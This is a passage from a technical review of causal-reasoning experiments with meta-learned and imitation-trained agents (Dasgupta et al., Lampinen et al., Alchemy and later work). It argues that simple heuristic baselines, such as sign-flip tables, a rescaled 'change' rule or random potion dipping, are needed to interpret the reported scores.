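The same trick does not help a player in the first experiment. There, the row for B = 5 lists the values associated with B: 3.33 for A, −3.33 for C and −1.67 for D. Reversing the signs gives the averages that the Optimal Associative Baseline uses, so the player picks C and earns nothing. At best, a player using the table matches this baseline, which the agent beat. The observing agent earned less than the intervening one, but its result is better evidence of causal reasoning.

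Results from the random version of the second experiment could help show whether the agent uses a table or a graph. In about a third of those games, the agent never saw an intervention on the variable that matters at the end. A player with only a table would average about 0 in these games. A player with a graph could still rule out some effects. For example, if setting A moved B, then setting B cannot move A, because the graph has no loops. Dasgupta and colleagues do not report results for these games separately.

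### Curved relationships and larger graphs

Dasgupta and colleagues also tried graphs in which each cause X contributes X + X², multiplied by the link weight and averaged over the number of causes. The sign flip fails here. With a single cause and a weight of 1, the effect averages

5 + 25 = 30 when the cause is at +5  
−5 + 25 = 20 when the cause is at −5

But the sign no longer changes, so a player can look up the old result and use it unchanged. Effects further along a chain keep their signs too. If the variable at 30 or 20 affects another variable in the same way, the second variable averages about 930 or 420, respectively. The ranking should therefore usually stay the same, and the unflipped table should do well. An agent trained on these graphs could learn to leave out the minus sign as easily as the first agent could learn to include it.

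The curved graphs would have been more informative in the observing condition, where the table has no advantage. The researchers left that condition out because the necessary conditional distributions were hard to calculate. They included the observing condition in a version with six variables and about 14 million possible graphs, and the agents ranked in the same order as before. Those graphs were linear, so for the intervening agent, having more variables only adds a row to the table.

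### Choices that depend on noise

The game normally draws new noise at every step, but in the third experiment it reused the noise from the fourth step in the fifth. This turned the last step into a counterfactual question: which variable would have been highest in the fourth step if the game had set this one to −5 instead? The textbook method is to infer the noise from what happened, change the set value, and recalculate everything with the same noise.

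This matters mainly when several variables tie for the highest average. Suppose two variables both average 0 and neither of the set values affects them. If they were 0.08 and −0.05 in the fourth step, they will have the same values in the fifth. A player that uses this gains about 0.06 per game on average when the two have independent noise, which is small in absolute terms but large for games where the expected reward is 0.

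The agent trained on this version earned more than the intervening agent (P = 2 × 10⁻⁵). The gain came entirely from games with such ties, and there was no difference in games where one variable clearly had the highest average. The workshop paper adds that the agent earned more than any player could without knowing the noise. This limit also applies to a whole class of players, and exceeding it rules out both the sign-flip table and the oracle from the second experiment.

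A slightly longer rule would still explain much of the result. It uses the table and breaks ties by picking the variable that was furthest above its usual value in the fourth step. This can fail when setting a variable blocks a route by which the noise travels, but otherwise it agrees with the textbook method. The experiment shows that the agent learned to carry noise over from one step to the next but, like the second experiment, doesn't show that it had a graph to carry the noise through.

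A model can learn this kind of dependence only if it appears in the training data. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) makes this point about several recent networks that predict treatment effects. In training, these networks see each simulated unit, such as a patient, under only one treatment, so they never learn how the outcomes of two treatments are related in the same unit. Dasgupta and colleagues' third agent could learn this kind of dependence because its training games reused the noise.

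### Later networks and the same comparison

The 2019 experiments seem to have no published replication. *causal-meta-rl* (threewisemonkeys-as, 2021) re-implements them in a code notebook and adds some experiments to evaluate the central claim. Researchers have mostly built new systems instead, and some of these avoid the problem with the table.

One solution is to make the agent produce the graph. Sauter, Acar and François-Lavet (2022), in *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery*, note that finding causal structure was not the main task in the earlier work. At each step, their agent can intervene, observe, or add, delete or reverse an arrow in a working graph, and at the end it loses a point for each arrow that is missing or wrong. A record of total effects is not enough, because the agent also has to work out whether A affects D directly or only through B. Their agent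 produced good graphs for small structures it had not met in training. This shows that meta-reinforcement learning can teach a network to find graphs when the reward depends on finding them, which the 2019 reward did not.

Another solution is to give the network no interventions to copy. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained a network on millions of simulated causal systems to predict the outcome of an intervention from a set of observations of each system. The network was given no results of interventions on the system in question, so it had none to look up and flip. The main correlational baseline, Dont-PFN, was trained on the same kind of simulated systems but predicted ordinary observations.

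Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN across six kinds of causal structure. In a further case, where the treatment was independent of the other input variables, Do-PFN did about as well as ordinary prediction models. The 2019 split showed the same pattern. Dont-PFN is a trained network rather than an exact upper limit on correlational performance, so beating it rules out less than beating the Optimal Associative Baseline did. But Dont-PFN had similar training, so Do-PFN is unlikely to have done better only because it had learned more about the simulated systems.

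Robertson and colleagues mention a method from 2025 that could not beat a baseline based on conditioning, even with two variables. In *ACTIVA*, by contrast, Sauter, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) report substantially better predictions than a correlational baseline. They also say that when observations cannot settle the answer, an ideal network would predict a mixture of the possible outcomes, weighted by how often each underlying system occurred in training. If the two small graphs with X and Y were equally common in training, it would predict a Y of about 0 half the time and about 5 the other half. A network can therefore do better than correlation partly by learning which graphs are common, and its advantage may shrink on systems unlike the ones it trained on.

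The scores still do not show what happens inside the network. Robertson and colleagues think Do-PFN may first discover the causal structure and then make the appropriate adjustment, as a statistician would, but they leave testing this to future work on the network's internals.

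## An imitation-trained agent against four simple rules

Four years after Dasgupta and colleagues published their game, Lampinen and colleagues scored the kind of rule missing from that work, one that reuses the results of interventions without a causal graph. Unlike the earlier agent, theirs learned only to predict an expert's next action from records of the expert's experiments, without acting or earning reward during training. Such records are passive data because someone else chose the actions, but they still show what happened when the expert set a variable.

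The agent then ran its own experiments on graphs with a link that no training graph contained. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its actions matched the expert's more often than they matched those of any of four simple rules. Lampinen and colleagues take this to suggest that it was learning complex causal strategies instead of heuristics or correlations. The comparison is good evidence that the agent did more than repeat its best result. But a slightly better rule that still uses no graph might explain much of the behavior that these four rules don't.

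### Five experiments, then a goal

Every episode has a new graph over five variables, A to E. Each variable has at most two causes, with link weights between −2 and 2. To set a variable's value, the environment adds up its weighted causes and some noise, then multiplies the total by 0.2 if it is negative (a leaky ReLU). Much of the comparison depends on how negative totals are treated.

The agent can set any variable to 4 or −4, which gives it ten possible actions. It first makes five interventions without a goal and sees every variable before and after each intervention. The environment then specifies a goal variable, and for two trials the agent earns whatever value that variable has after its action.

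The expert begins its experiments at a random variable, works through the rest in a fixed order, and chooses between 4 and −4 at random each time. Once it has a goal, it takes the action that raises the named variable most. Training adjusts the agent's network, a transformer, to maximise

Σ log p(expert's action | everything seen so far in the episode)

This is behavioural cloning, the plainest form of imitation.

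The training graphs have 1,277 different structures, and D does not affect E, directly or indirectly, in any of them. In the test graphs, D is the main influence on E, the variable to raise. D is the best variable to set in one test condition, and lies on the path from the best variable to E in the other. The agent can't treat a test graph as a training graph with the variables relabeled, because each variable has its own inputs and actions, and nothing in the network's design makes them interchangeable.

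### What each rule does

The rules take over once the agent has finished its experiments. If the goal is to raise E, they choose as follows:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Value | Repeat the action that gave the highest value of E |
| Change | Find the action that changed E most in either direction; repeat it if E rose, or reverse its sign if E fell |
| Total correlation | Fit a separate regression of E on each of the other four variables; set the one with the largest slope, in the direction of that slope |
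| Partial correlation | Fit one regression of E on the other four together, so that each slope allows for the other three variables; then choose in the same way |

"Value" and "change" are interventional rules. An agent that only matched "change" could already be running experiments and using the results, so an agent that outperforms "change" shows more than sensitivity to interventions.

The two correlation rules are easier to beat than Dasgupta and colleagues' correlational player, which had the exact joint distribution. These rules have only the values from a handful of experiments. The partial-correlation rule also misses indirect causes. If D affects C and C affects E, D adds little to the prediction of E once C is in the regression, so the rule sets C even if setting D would raise E more.

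In a version with ten variables, only five matter in each episode, and a cue indicates which. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when they formed a set that never occurred in training. The correlation rules did very badly. Lampinen and colleagues explain that with so few experiments, at least one of the five irrelevant variables is fairly likely to correlate with the goal by chance. Irrelevant variables also vary less on average, which inflates their slopes. A regression restricted to the five variables in the cue would avoid this problem. Because the correlation rules lacked that restriction, the agent's lead over them is weak evidence of causal reasoning.

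### When the rules miss the best action

Take a simplified graph in which only A and D affect E. Leave out the noise, and suppose that every variable starts at 0:

E = 0.9A − 1.5D, shrunk to a fifth if negative

The agent tries A = 4 and sees E at 3.6. It tries D = 4, which would put E at −6, but the shrinkage leaves it at −1.2. "Value" picks A = 4 because 3.6 is the highest result. "Change" also picks A = 4, since 3.6 is a larger change than 1.2. The best action is D = −4, which raises E to 6. (The agent could also set E itself to 4, but that is still worse than 6.)

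To find the best action, a player has to know that negative results are scaled down. It can then recognize −1.2 as a scaled-down −6 and expect +6 from the opposite setting.

Whether the rules go wrong depends on the signs that the agent happened to try:

| Experiments | "Value" | "Change" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 4, D = 4 | A = 4, earning 3.6 | A = 4, earning 3.6 | D = −4, earning 6 |
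| A = 4, D = −4 | D = −4, earning 6 | D = −4, earning 6 | D = −4, earning 6 |
| A = −4, D = 4 | A = −4, earning −0.72 | D = −4, earning 6 | D = −4, earning 6 |
| A = −4, D = −4 | D = −4, earning 6 | D = −4, earning 6 | D = −4, earning 6 |

The four cases are equally likely if the agent copies the expert's random signs. "Change" then agrees with the expert in three cases out of four and earns 5.4 on average, which is 90% of the maximum. An agent could come close to the optimal reward in this graph by following "change", so a high reward alone would be weak evidence of causal reasoning. Action agreement better distinguishes "change" from the expert's policy, at 75% against 100%.

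Lampinen and colleagues did not score a baseline that multiplies every negative reading of E by five and then applies "change". In the example, this rule treats −1.2 as −6 and picks D = −4 in all four cases. It uses a fact about how variables respond, but no causal graph. The agent's lead over "change" could therefore come largely from having learned about the shrinkage.

A chain of causes can defeat the rescaled rule. Suppose D affects E only through C, with the same shrinkage at both steps:

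C = −1.5D  
E = 1.5C

Setting C to 4 puts E at 6. Setting D to 4 puts C at −1.2 after shrinkage, which would put E at −1.8, but E shrinks too, to −0.36. The rescaled rule converts −0.36 back to −1.8, so it estimates a reward of only 1.8 for D = −4 and selects C = 4 for a reward of 6. But setting D to −4 puts C at 6 and E at 9. A player can work this out from the same experiments if it notices that D moved C and that C moves E, which means the effect of D on E shrank twice.

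This comes much closer to using a causal graph, and chains like this one can occur in the test. If the agent reliably chose D = −4 after seeing only D = 4, no rule based on E alone could explain that choice. The paper doesn't report these cases separately.

### An imitator and its teacher

The overlap between the rules and the expert makes the agreement figures hard to interpret, but it doesn't create the agent's lead. Only the discriminating trials contribute to the difference:

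agreement with expert − agreement with rule = d × (e − r)

Here d is the share of trials on which the rule and the expert choose different actions. On those trials, the agent takes the expert's action with frequency e and the rule's action with frequency r. The paper reports that the agent matches the expert significantly more closely than it matches any rule, so e must be larger than r for all four rules.

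How much larger depends on d, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose the agent agreed with the expert ten percentage points more often than with "change", and always took one of their two actions. If the two differed on a quarter of trials, the agent would match the expert on 70% of those trials. If they differed on an eighth, it would match the expert on 90%. At 70%, the agent would still follow the simple rule, or something like it, fairly often.

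Using the expert as the standard is also a problem because training rewards the network for assigning high probability to the expert's actions, and agreement with the expert measures nearly the same thing. On familiar structures, high agreement therefore mainly shows that training worked. If the researchers had used "change" as the teacher, a successful agent would have matched "change" best.

What the expert knows also matters. Lampinen and colleagues write that it plans from the causal structure it has inferred, but when they describe the procedure, they say only that it takes the optimal action. If the expert is an oracle that gets the true graph, some of the agent's disagreements with it may come only from noise in the experiments.

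Even an agent that learns only to copy can end up with a strategy unlike its teacher's. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained language models on a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Some of the models earned a training reward only for choosing the same option as a standard algorithm, UCB, which adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried:

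score = average payoff so far + 0.5 × √(log t / times tried)

where t is the number of the current trial. These models often earned more than UCB itself. They did it with variants that could abandon an option too early after a few poor results. The trained models were more prone than untrained ones to settle permanently on a bad option early in the game, although their average scores had improved.

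Chen and colleagues found this by comparing the models' choices with a greedy rule as well as with the teacher. The same check would help with the causal-graph agent. If its departures from the expert tended to match the choices "change" would make, that would suggest it sometimes used this simpler rule. Departures with no such pattern would look more like noise.

### The link that training left out

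The strongest evidence comes from the test graphs, where the agent can't simply repeat what it learned about each goal. In training, setting D never raised E, so the expert had no reason to use D for that. A network that had learned a list of useful variables for each goal would not use D to raise E at test, but the agent did. It earned close to the optimal reward in both test conditions and still matched the expert better than any of the rules did.

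This shows that the agent had learned a procedure general enough to work for a new pair of variables, but the procedure need not involve a graph. "Change" and its rescaled version treat all variables alike, so leaving a link out of training would not affect them either. The held-out link rules out memorised answers, and the comparison with "change" rules out the simplest way of reusing results, but neither rules out the rescaled rule.

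The agent did depend on its experiments. It performed much worse when the researchers replaced the interventions with plain observation in both training and testing, and worse still with no exploration at all.

### Linear graphs and a narrower training set

Lampinen and colleagues also ran a version without the shrinkage. In the example with A and D, setting D to 4 now puts E at −6, and "change" correctly picks D = −4. With a linear graph, "change" is close to the sign-flip table that would have done well in Dasgupta and colleagues' game. As expected, all the rules came closer to the expert in this version. The agent still matched the expert better than it matched the rules, but only "somewhat" better, according to the paper.

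Some of this remaining difference could arise because "Change" compares E before and after an intervention, so its result depends on the variable's starting value. Suppose each unit of A raises E by 1.2 and each unit of D raises it by 1. If A starts at 1, setting it to 4 raises E by 3.6. If D starts at −1, setting it to 4 raises E by 5. "Change" picks D, although A = 4 would leave E higher. A rule that divided the change in E by how far A or D moved would correctly pick A, also without using a graph.

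Lampinen and colleagues also trained the agent on linear graphs and then tested it on graphs with the shrinkage. It earned over 75% of the optimal reward, which they call some robustness. They give no scores for the rules on this test, but "change" earns 90% of the maximum in the example with A and D, so a simple rule might do as well as the agent here.

Two more runs removed links from the training graphs and kept the test graphs the same:

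| Training structures | What D can affect in training | What can affect E in training | Result on the test graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,277 | A, B, C | A, B, C | Close to optimal |
| 428 | A, B | B, C | Some generalisation, but weaker |
| 195 | A | B, C | Poor, with overfitting as training went on |

Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to variety. They are probably right, but the narrower training sets also gave the agent less practice with D. With 195 structures, D could only help to raise A. A run with equally few structures but more roles for D would separate the two explanations.

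These results mean that the successful run depended on its training data, and that imitating an expert doesn't automatically produce a general procedure. The agent should therefore also be compared with a baseline that assumes every graph is one of the training graphs. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used a baseline of this kind for three simpler kinds of task, such as estimating the mix of balls in an urn. Its "memorizing predictor" makes the best possible predictions on the assumption that every task is one that occurred in training. The paper also used a "generalizing predictor", which allows for any task in the range from which the researchers drew the training tasks.

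Transformers behaved like either a memorising predictor or a generalising one, depending on their training. Training on more varied tasks made them behave more like the generalising predictor. With an intermediate number of tasks, longer training shifted them back towards memorising.

On the causal graphs, a memorising player would rule out any effect of D on E. If E jumped after it set D, it would treat the jump as noise, and it would have no reason to choose D when it later had to raise E. The agent trained on 1,277 structures clearly did better than this player. The agent trained on 195 may have behaved like it, since that agent generalised poorly and overfitted as training continued. Scoring the player on the same graphs would show whether the second agent had memorised its training graphs or failed in some other way.

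### Objects, wands and chance levels

Lampinen and colleagues did not use the four rules in the rest of their paper. Its other experiments involve choosing objects and rely on the task's design to exclude shortcuts. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced these tasks for reinforcement learning agents. The objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these dimensions is secretly chosen, and the agent earns a reward for picking an object that is unique in that dimension.

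The agent has three trials to experiment with a magic wand that changes one feature of an object. On the last trial it has no wand, and a different object is unique in each dimension. A preference for red objects, or for triangles, therefore does no better than chance.

Some of the experiments also rule out the shortcut of picking the object the agent has just changed. The objects start out in matching pairs, so changing one leaves its former partner unique, and picking the changed object always fails. The imitation-trained agent saw this harder arrangement in at most two dimensions during training, but it coped when all three had it. Training it to predict explanations of the rewards helped considerably.

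The design can't exclude one simple rule, which is to remember which kind of change brought a reward and then pick the object that is unique in the same way. This rule applies "repeat what worked" to dimensions instead of actions. It is also the optimal strategy, so no trial can distinguish it from causal reasoning. A score above chance therefore shows that the agent experiments and uses the result, but not whether it also has a causal model.

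The same applies to the paper's test of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The researchers turned the task into text and gave the model four example games in which only two of the three dimensions ever counted. When the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, the model also succeeded in games where the third dimension counted. It still did far better than the chance rate of 25% when the researchers added a fourth object to the final choice.

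Chinchilla's performance depended on how the expert in its examples behaved. In the original examples, the expert always tested colour, then shape, then texture. In another set, the expert stopped experimenting once it had found the right dimension. When texture was never the right dimension in these examples, the expert never tested it, and the model did drastically worse when texture counted. The model seems to have relied partly on the demonstrated routine. A baseline that copied the routine and ignored the results would have shown how much of the score copying alone could explain.

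### Teachers and evidence in later work

Since 2025, several researchers have varied what the teacher shows or what the learner sees. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) used a maze game and a task in which a robot fits a peg into a hole. Experts who lacked some information about the task explored more, and agents that copied them did better on unseen tasks. An expert who knows the answer has little reason to demonstrate how to find it. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by having their expert test every variable in every episode.

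Simply copying an expert's actions can also fail to reproduce the expert's results. In a simulation in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behavioural cloning did not match the expert's performance, but a version that used a causal graph to select its inputs did. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) trains a small language model on preferences between possible interventions instead of having it imitate a fixed expert. The model's prompt already lists the direct causes of each variable, so the model learns which experiments to run on a known graph.

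In an interview recorded in December 2023 for the Causal Bandits Podcast episode *Causal Inference with LLMs and Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Lampinen said that his training data contained many interventions, while ordinary text probably contains more correlations. Models trained on ordinary text might therefore learn more correlational strategies. The closest follow-up, *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026), tested what happens when learners see observations and interventions that conflict.

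Xun trained small transformers to predict Y after somebody sets X. In all 50 test systems, X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes their correlation negative. Every system is therefore a discriminating trial between correlation and causation. Three models, each trained and tested with a different kind of evidence, gave these results:

| Evidence | Right direction | Nearly flat | Wrong direction |
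|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Doubling the number of interventions did not help the model that saw both observations and interventions. When Xun removed the observations from its input, without retraining, it got the direction right in seven of nine systems. It had learned to use interventions, but the observations interfered. The agent that copied the expert got most of its evidence from clean experiments, so agents like it may have the same problem when observations are mixed in.

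Xun also calculated how a perfect line-fitter would do with the same intervention results. Because of noise, it would get the direction wrong 26% of the time from a single set of results and 9% after averaging over eight sets. Xun used the averaged version for the table, so four errors in 50 are about what the line-fitter would make. Fitting a line to past interventions requires no causal graph, so the model's success with interventions alone doesn't show that it had one.

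An even simpler rule, always predicting an increase, would have beaten it with a score of 50 out of 50, because X raised Y in every training and test system. Xun found the problem by testing the models on textbook-style problems with effects in both directions. When the true effect was negative, the models trained on interventions still predicted an increase 96.3% of the time.

Xun then retrained the models on systems with effects of either sign. On new systems of the same kind, the model that saw only interventions predicted effects averaging 74% of their true size. A player that always predicts an increase could not do this. The model that also saw observations averaged slightly below 0% on the same measure. On the textbook-style problems, both retrained models still tended to predict an increase.

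## Alchemy: agents that scored like random mixing

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) included a crude rule as a baseline from the start, whereas Xun found a winning simple rule only after the main test. In the game, an agent must experiment to learn what a set of potions does. Two of the strongest reinforcement-learning agents of the time scored about the same as a player that dips stones into potions at random. Later agents have scored far higher, but the simple rules used as baselines are too weak to show how they do it.

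### Stones, potions and a hidden chemistry

Each trial begins with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a marker on each shows whether it is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Potions come in six colours. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The agent earns a stone's value by dropping it into the cauldron before the trial ends.

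A hidden set of rules, the chemistry, determines what each potion does. It stays fixed for an episode of ten trials, and then the game draws a new one from 167,424 possibilities. An agent can therefore experiment in early trials and use what it learns in later ones, but only general principles, not the effects of particular potions, carry over to the next episode. For example, the colours always form the same pairs, such as red and green, and the two potions in a pair have opposite effects.

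Every stone has three hidden coordinates, each −1 or 1, which place it on one of the eight corners of a cube. A potion changes one coordinate in one direction and does nothing to a stone that is already at that end. The stone's value is

value = c₁ + c₂ + c₃, except that (1, 1, 1) is worth 15

A stone at (1, 1, −1) is worth 1 point. The potion that raises the third coordinate makes it worth 15, and the opposite potion takes it back to 1. In three quarters of episodes, some edges of the cube are missing, so a potion works only on certain stones, and a stone may have to lose value before it can reach 15.

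Wang and colleagues call the cube a causal graph, but its corners are states of a stone rather than variables, and a stone can move both ways along an edge. In the terms of the earlier cases, each dip is an intervention and the chemistry determines its result.

### Three reference players

The oracle gets a full description of the chemistry. It evaluates every sequence of dips and deposits to the end of the trial, then takes the first action of the best one.

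The ideal observer starts with every chemistry as a possibility and, after each dip, discards those that conflict with the result. It searches ahead as the oracle does, but weights each outcome by its probability under the remaining chemistries. It therefore experiments whenever the result is likely to help later in the trial. Planning across all ten trials would take too much computation, so its score is below the true maximum. The gap is probably small, because Wang and colleagues found that a single trial is generally enough to rule out most of the possibilities.

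The random heuristic picks a stone at random and dips it into random potions until the stone is worth 15. It then puts the stone into the cauldron and starts on another. When the potions run out, it deposits any stone with a positive value. The heuristic has no memory and uses no information about what the potions do, but it does use each stone's value to decide when to stop.

### A score of 156

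The two trained agents were IMPALA and VMPO. Both played the full game, a 3D scene in which the agent has to carry the stones about, and VMPO also trained on a symbolic version, in which it just chooses a stone and a container. Training ran to more than four million episodes in 3D and a billion in the symbolic version. These are the average scores over 1,000 test episodes:

| Player | Score | Share of the distance from heuristic to ideal observer |
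|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 | 103% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 100% |
| VMPO, 3D | 156.2 | 8% |
| VMPO, symbolic | 155.4 | 7% |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 0% |
| IMPALA, 3D | 140.2 | −4% |

The last column comes from a simple calculation, here for VMPO in 3D:

(156.2 − 145.7) / (284.4 − 145.7) = 10.5 / 138.7 ≈ 0.08

VMPO's score of 156 is easy to misread without both an upper and a lower reference score. It is about a third of 450, the total for three 15-point stones in each of ten trials, but the potions run out before even the oracle can reach 450. VMPO earns 55% of the ideal observer's score, only slightly more than the 51% that random dipping earns.

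A significance test would not have prevented the mistake. VMPO's lead over the heuristic in 3D is nearly five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. VMPO had learned to do slightly better than random dipping, but it gained only a small part of the extra score that knowing the chemistry would bring.

### Evidence that the agent gathered and did not use

VMPO scored the same in the symbolic version of Alchemy, which removes the difficulty of handling objects, as it did in the 3D version. This suggests that clumsy handling wasn't hiding an understanding of the chemistry in 3D.

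Wang and colleagues then counted the potions each agent used. The ideal observer used fewer in the tenth trial than in the first, when it still had to experiment. VMPO used more than the ideal observer in the first trial and did not use fewer by the tenth.

Next, they measured how much VMPO's own actions had revealed. They applied the ideal observer's method of elimination to the results of VMPO's dips and calculated

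remaining uncertainty = log(number of chemistries still possible)

In base 2, this starts at about 17.4 and reaches 0 when only one chemistry is left. VMPO's dips effectively revealed the chemistry, so it had the evidence it needed, unlike an agent that stops experimenting too early. But it kept dipping as if it had learned nothing.

That doesn't mean VMPO had learned to experiment, because random dipping also produces up to twelve results per trial. Wang and colleagues left the random heuristic out of this comparison because it keeps no beliefs about the chemistry, but the calculation needs only a record of dips, which the heuristic could have supplied. Including it could have shown whether VMPO's experiments were more informative than random dips.

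### Two policies that differ in one piece of knowledge

Wang and colleagues also tested whether VMPO knew that potions come in opposite pairs. They wrote two policies, one with this knowledge built in and one without. Both update their beliefs about the chemistry after each dip. For every available action, they predict the stones that would result and add up their values to get a total V. They then choose action a with probability

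p(a) = exp(Vₐ) / Σ exp(V)

where the sum runs over all the available actions. Better actions are more likely, but the policy sometimes picks a worse one.

In an invented example, a green potion has just raised a stone's value from −1 to 1, and the player can now dip the stone into a red potion or leave it alone. The policy that accounts for potion pairs predicts that the red potion will undo the change and lower the stone's value by 2 points, while the other policy predicts no change on average.

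| Policy | Dips into red | Leaves the stone alone |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about pairs | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Doesn't know about pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the agent chooses red, that is evidence for the ignorant policy over the other by about 4 to 1. If it leaves the stone alone, that is evidence for the other policy by a little under 2 to 1.

The researchers ran the same comparison on policies with known levels of knowledge. The policy with pair knowledge fitted the ideal observer better, and the one without it fitted the random heuristic better. VMPO resembled the random heuristic.

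This makes the result easier to trust, but the comparison didn't include a policy that mixes at random. Both policies learn from results and look one step ahead. VMPO's better fit to the ignorant policy gives no evidence of pair knowledge, but it doesn't show that VMPO played like that policy. Including the random heuristic, with an allowance for error, would have tested directly whether VMPO was dipping at random, as it appeared to Wang and colleagues on informal inspection.

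### What the agent lacked

To find out why VMPO failed, Wang and colleagues gave it information that a player normally has to work out. When the symbolic agent received a full description of the chemistry, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's. A list of the chemistries still consistent with its results helped nearly as much. With this list, VMPO used fewer potions by the last trial, and its choices now fitted the policy that accounts for pairs. Because the agent could evidently use the hidden structure when given it, Wang and colleagues concluded that it had failed to identify that structure on its own.

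In the 3D version, the extra information helped less unless the agent also received the symbolic description of the scene. The agent seems to have had trouble connecting the chemistry with what it saw.

In a further experiment, the researchers also trained VMPO to predict how many stones had each feature and how many potions there were of each colour. These counts contain no information about the chemistry, and the agent received no extra information at test, yet its score on the symbolic version approached the ideal observer's. Training it to predict the chemistry itself helped less. VMPO's network may therefore have been able to infer the chemistry all along but have lacked a usable representation of the objects in front of it.

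AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, found a likely reason why agents scored like random mixing. In the original symbolic game, the agent selects a potion by its position, but the colour at each position changes from trial to trial, so the same action can apply a pink potion in one trial and an orange one in the next. A much smaller agent that selected potions by colour scored 272.85, which is 92% of the way from the heuristic's score to the ideal observer's. With the original format for inputs and actions, it scored 156.34, almost exactly the same as VMPO.

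AlKhamissi and colleagues also ran each version without storing earlier results in its memory:

| Format | With stored results | Without stored results |
|---|---|---|
| Potions by colour | 272.85 | 168.88 |
| Original inputs and actions | 156.34 | 156.70 |

The agent with the original format played no worse without those results, so it had not been using them. This is more direct evidence than VMPO's potion counts, because it comes from removing the information and checking whether the agent plays worse.

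VMPO's result still counts as a failure at the game as it stood, since a billion episodes gave it plenty of opportunity to learn that colour matters and position doesn't. But its low score is weaker evidence than it first appeared that the agent can't infer hidden structure.

### A table with 48 entries

An agent that scores 272.85 is clearly not mixing at random, but it is harder to tell what it does instead, because nobody scored a rule between the random heuristic and the ideal observer.

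One candidate heuristic is to keep a table of results. Within an episode, stones have eight possible appearances and potions have six colours, which makes 48 combinations. A player could record the result of each combination it tries, repeat those that raised a stone's value, avoid those that didn't, and otherwise experiment. An episode supplies 120 potions, enough to fill most of the table. This rule would be interventional but would use no knowledge of the cube or of opposite pairs.

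AlKhamissi and colleagues' agent has much of this table built in, since its memory stores the stone's features, the potion's colour and the result of each dip. Its mistakes also look like those of a table. The researchers counted dips that had no effect and that a player who understood the game would have avoided. The ideal observer made none. The agent made fewer than the random heuristic, perhaps partly because training penalised useless dips, but it still made many that knowledge of opposite pairs would have prevented. It also often failed to use a potion's effect on one stone to infer its effect on another that differed in a single feature. An agent relying on a table would miss both kinds of inference, because a table stores each combination separately.

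Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) write that agents like VMPO fail to learn to explore first and then exploit what they find. The researchers instead trained a network to predict how the symbolic game responds to actions. Such a network could in principle learn the regularities that a table misses, but a player that knows the rules and plans badly could still score below random dipping. A score that low wouldn't by itself prove that an agent doesn't know the rules.

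### Using evidence and gathering it, tested separately

*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) removed the need to experiment. A small transformer received a list of dips and results from one chemistry, with everything about one pair of potions left out, and had to predict what a potion from that pair would do. It eventually mastered the task, so a small network can learn this kind of inference when it receives the evidence in a usable form.

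During training, the model learned a shortcut based on the stones' values. A stone worth 15, for instance, can only turn into one worth 1, so the values narrow down which stones a single potion can produce. Two of the three stones that the shortcut suggests are wrong, because they result from potions whose effects the model has already seen. For part of training, the shortcut made the model worse at identifying which half of the cube held the answer.

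In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only how well agents gather evidence. The agents chose which stone and potion to try but earned nothing for valuable stones. The researchers measured how well a separate predictor could use the results to forecast ten further dips. They included a random policy, the baseline missing from the 2021 measure of remaining uncertainty.

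The random policy was a useful baseline in a version of Alchemy where one type of stone gives random results. Agents trained to seek surprising results gathered worse evidence than the random policy did. Surprise is a poor guide here because the unpredictable stone stays surprising however often an agent tries it. Agents rewarded for improving later predictions did best. Neither paper reports game scores against the three original players.

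### Language models at the cauldron

In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) turned the symbolic game into text and tested language models that had not been trained on it. They expressed each score as a share of the oracle's and compared it with the random heuristic's, but not with the ideal observer's. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

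Given only a basic description of the game, Gemini 2.5 and, by a smaller margin, o4-mini scored significantly higher than the heuristic, but Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o did not. Each model's score was an average over ten episodes, which has a standard error of about 15 points, judging by the spread of the 2021 scores. A lead as small as VMPO's would probably not have been statistically significant, so the models that beat the heuristic must have had a much larger lead.

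An agent's score as a percentage of the oracle's needs to be read alongside the heuristic's. In the 2021 game, the heuristic earned 51% of the oracle's score, so a model at 60% would have closed only about a fifth of the gap between the heuristic and the oracle.

The lack of an ideal observer matters most for the paper's measure of learning, which is the average score in the last five trials minus the score in the first. In the 2021 game, the ideal observer scored only 4.1 points less than the oracle over a whole episode. Even if that whole gap came from the first trial, the ideal observer would score 24.8 points in that trial, or 86% of the oracle's 28.9. If the text version is similar, a perfect learner that knows the general principles can improve by no more than about 14 percentage points, while a model that starts badly can improve by more. Gemini 2.5 showed no significant improvement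 without help, which Sawyer and colleagues attribute to how much it had already learned in the first trial.

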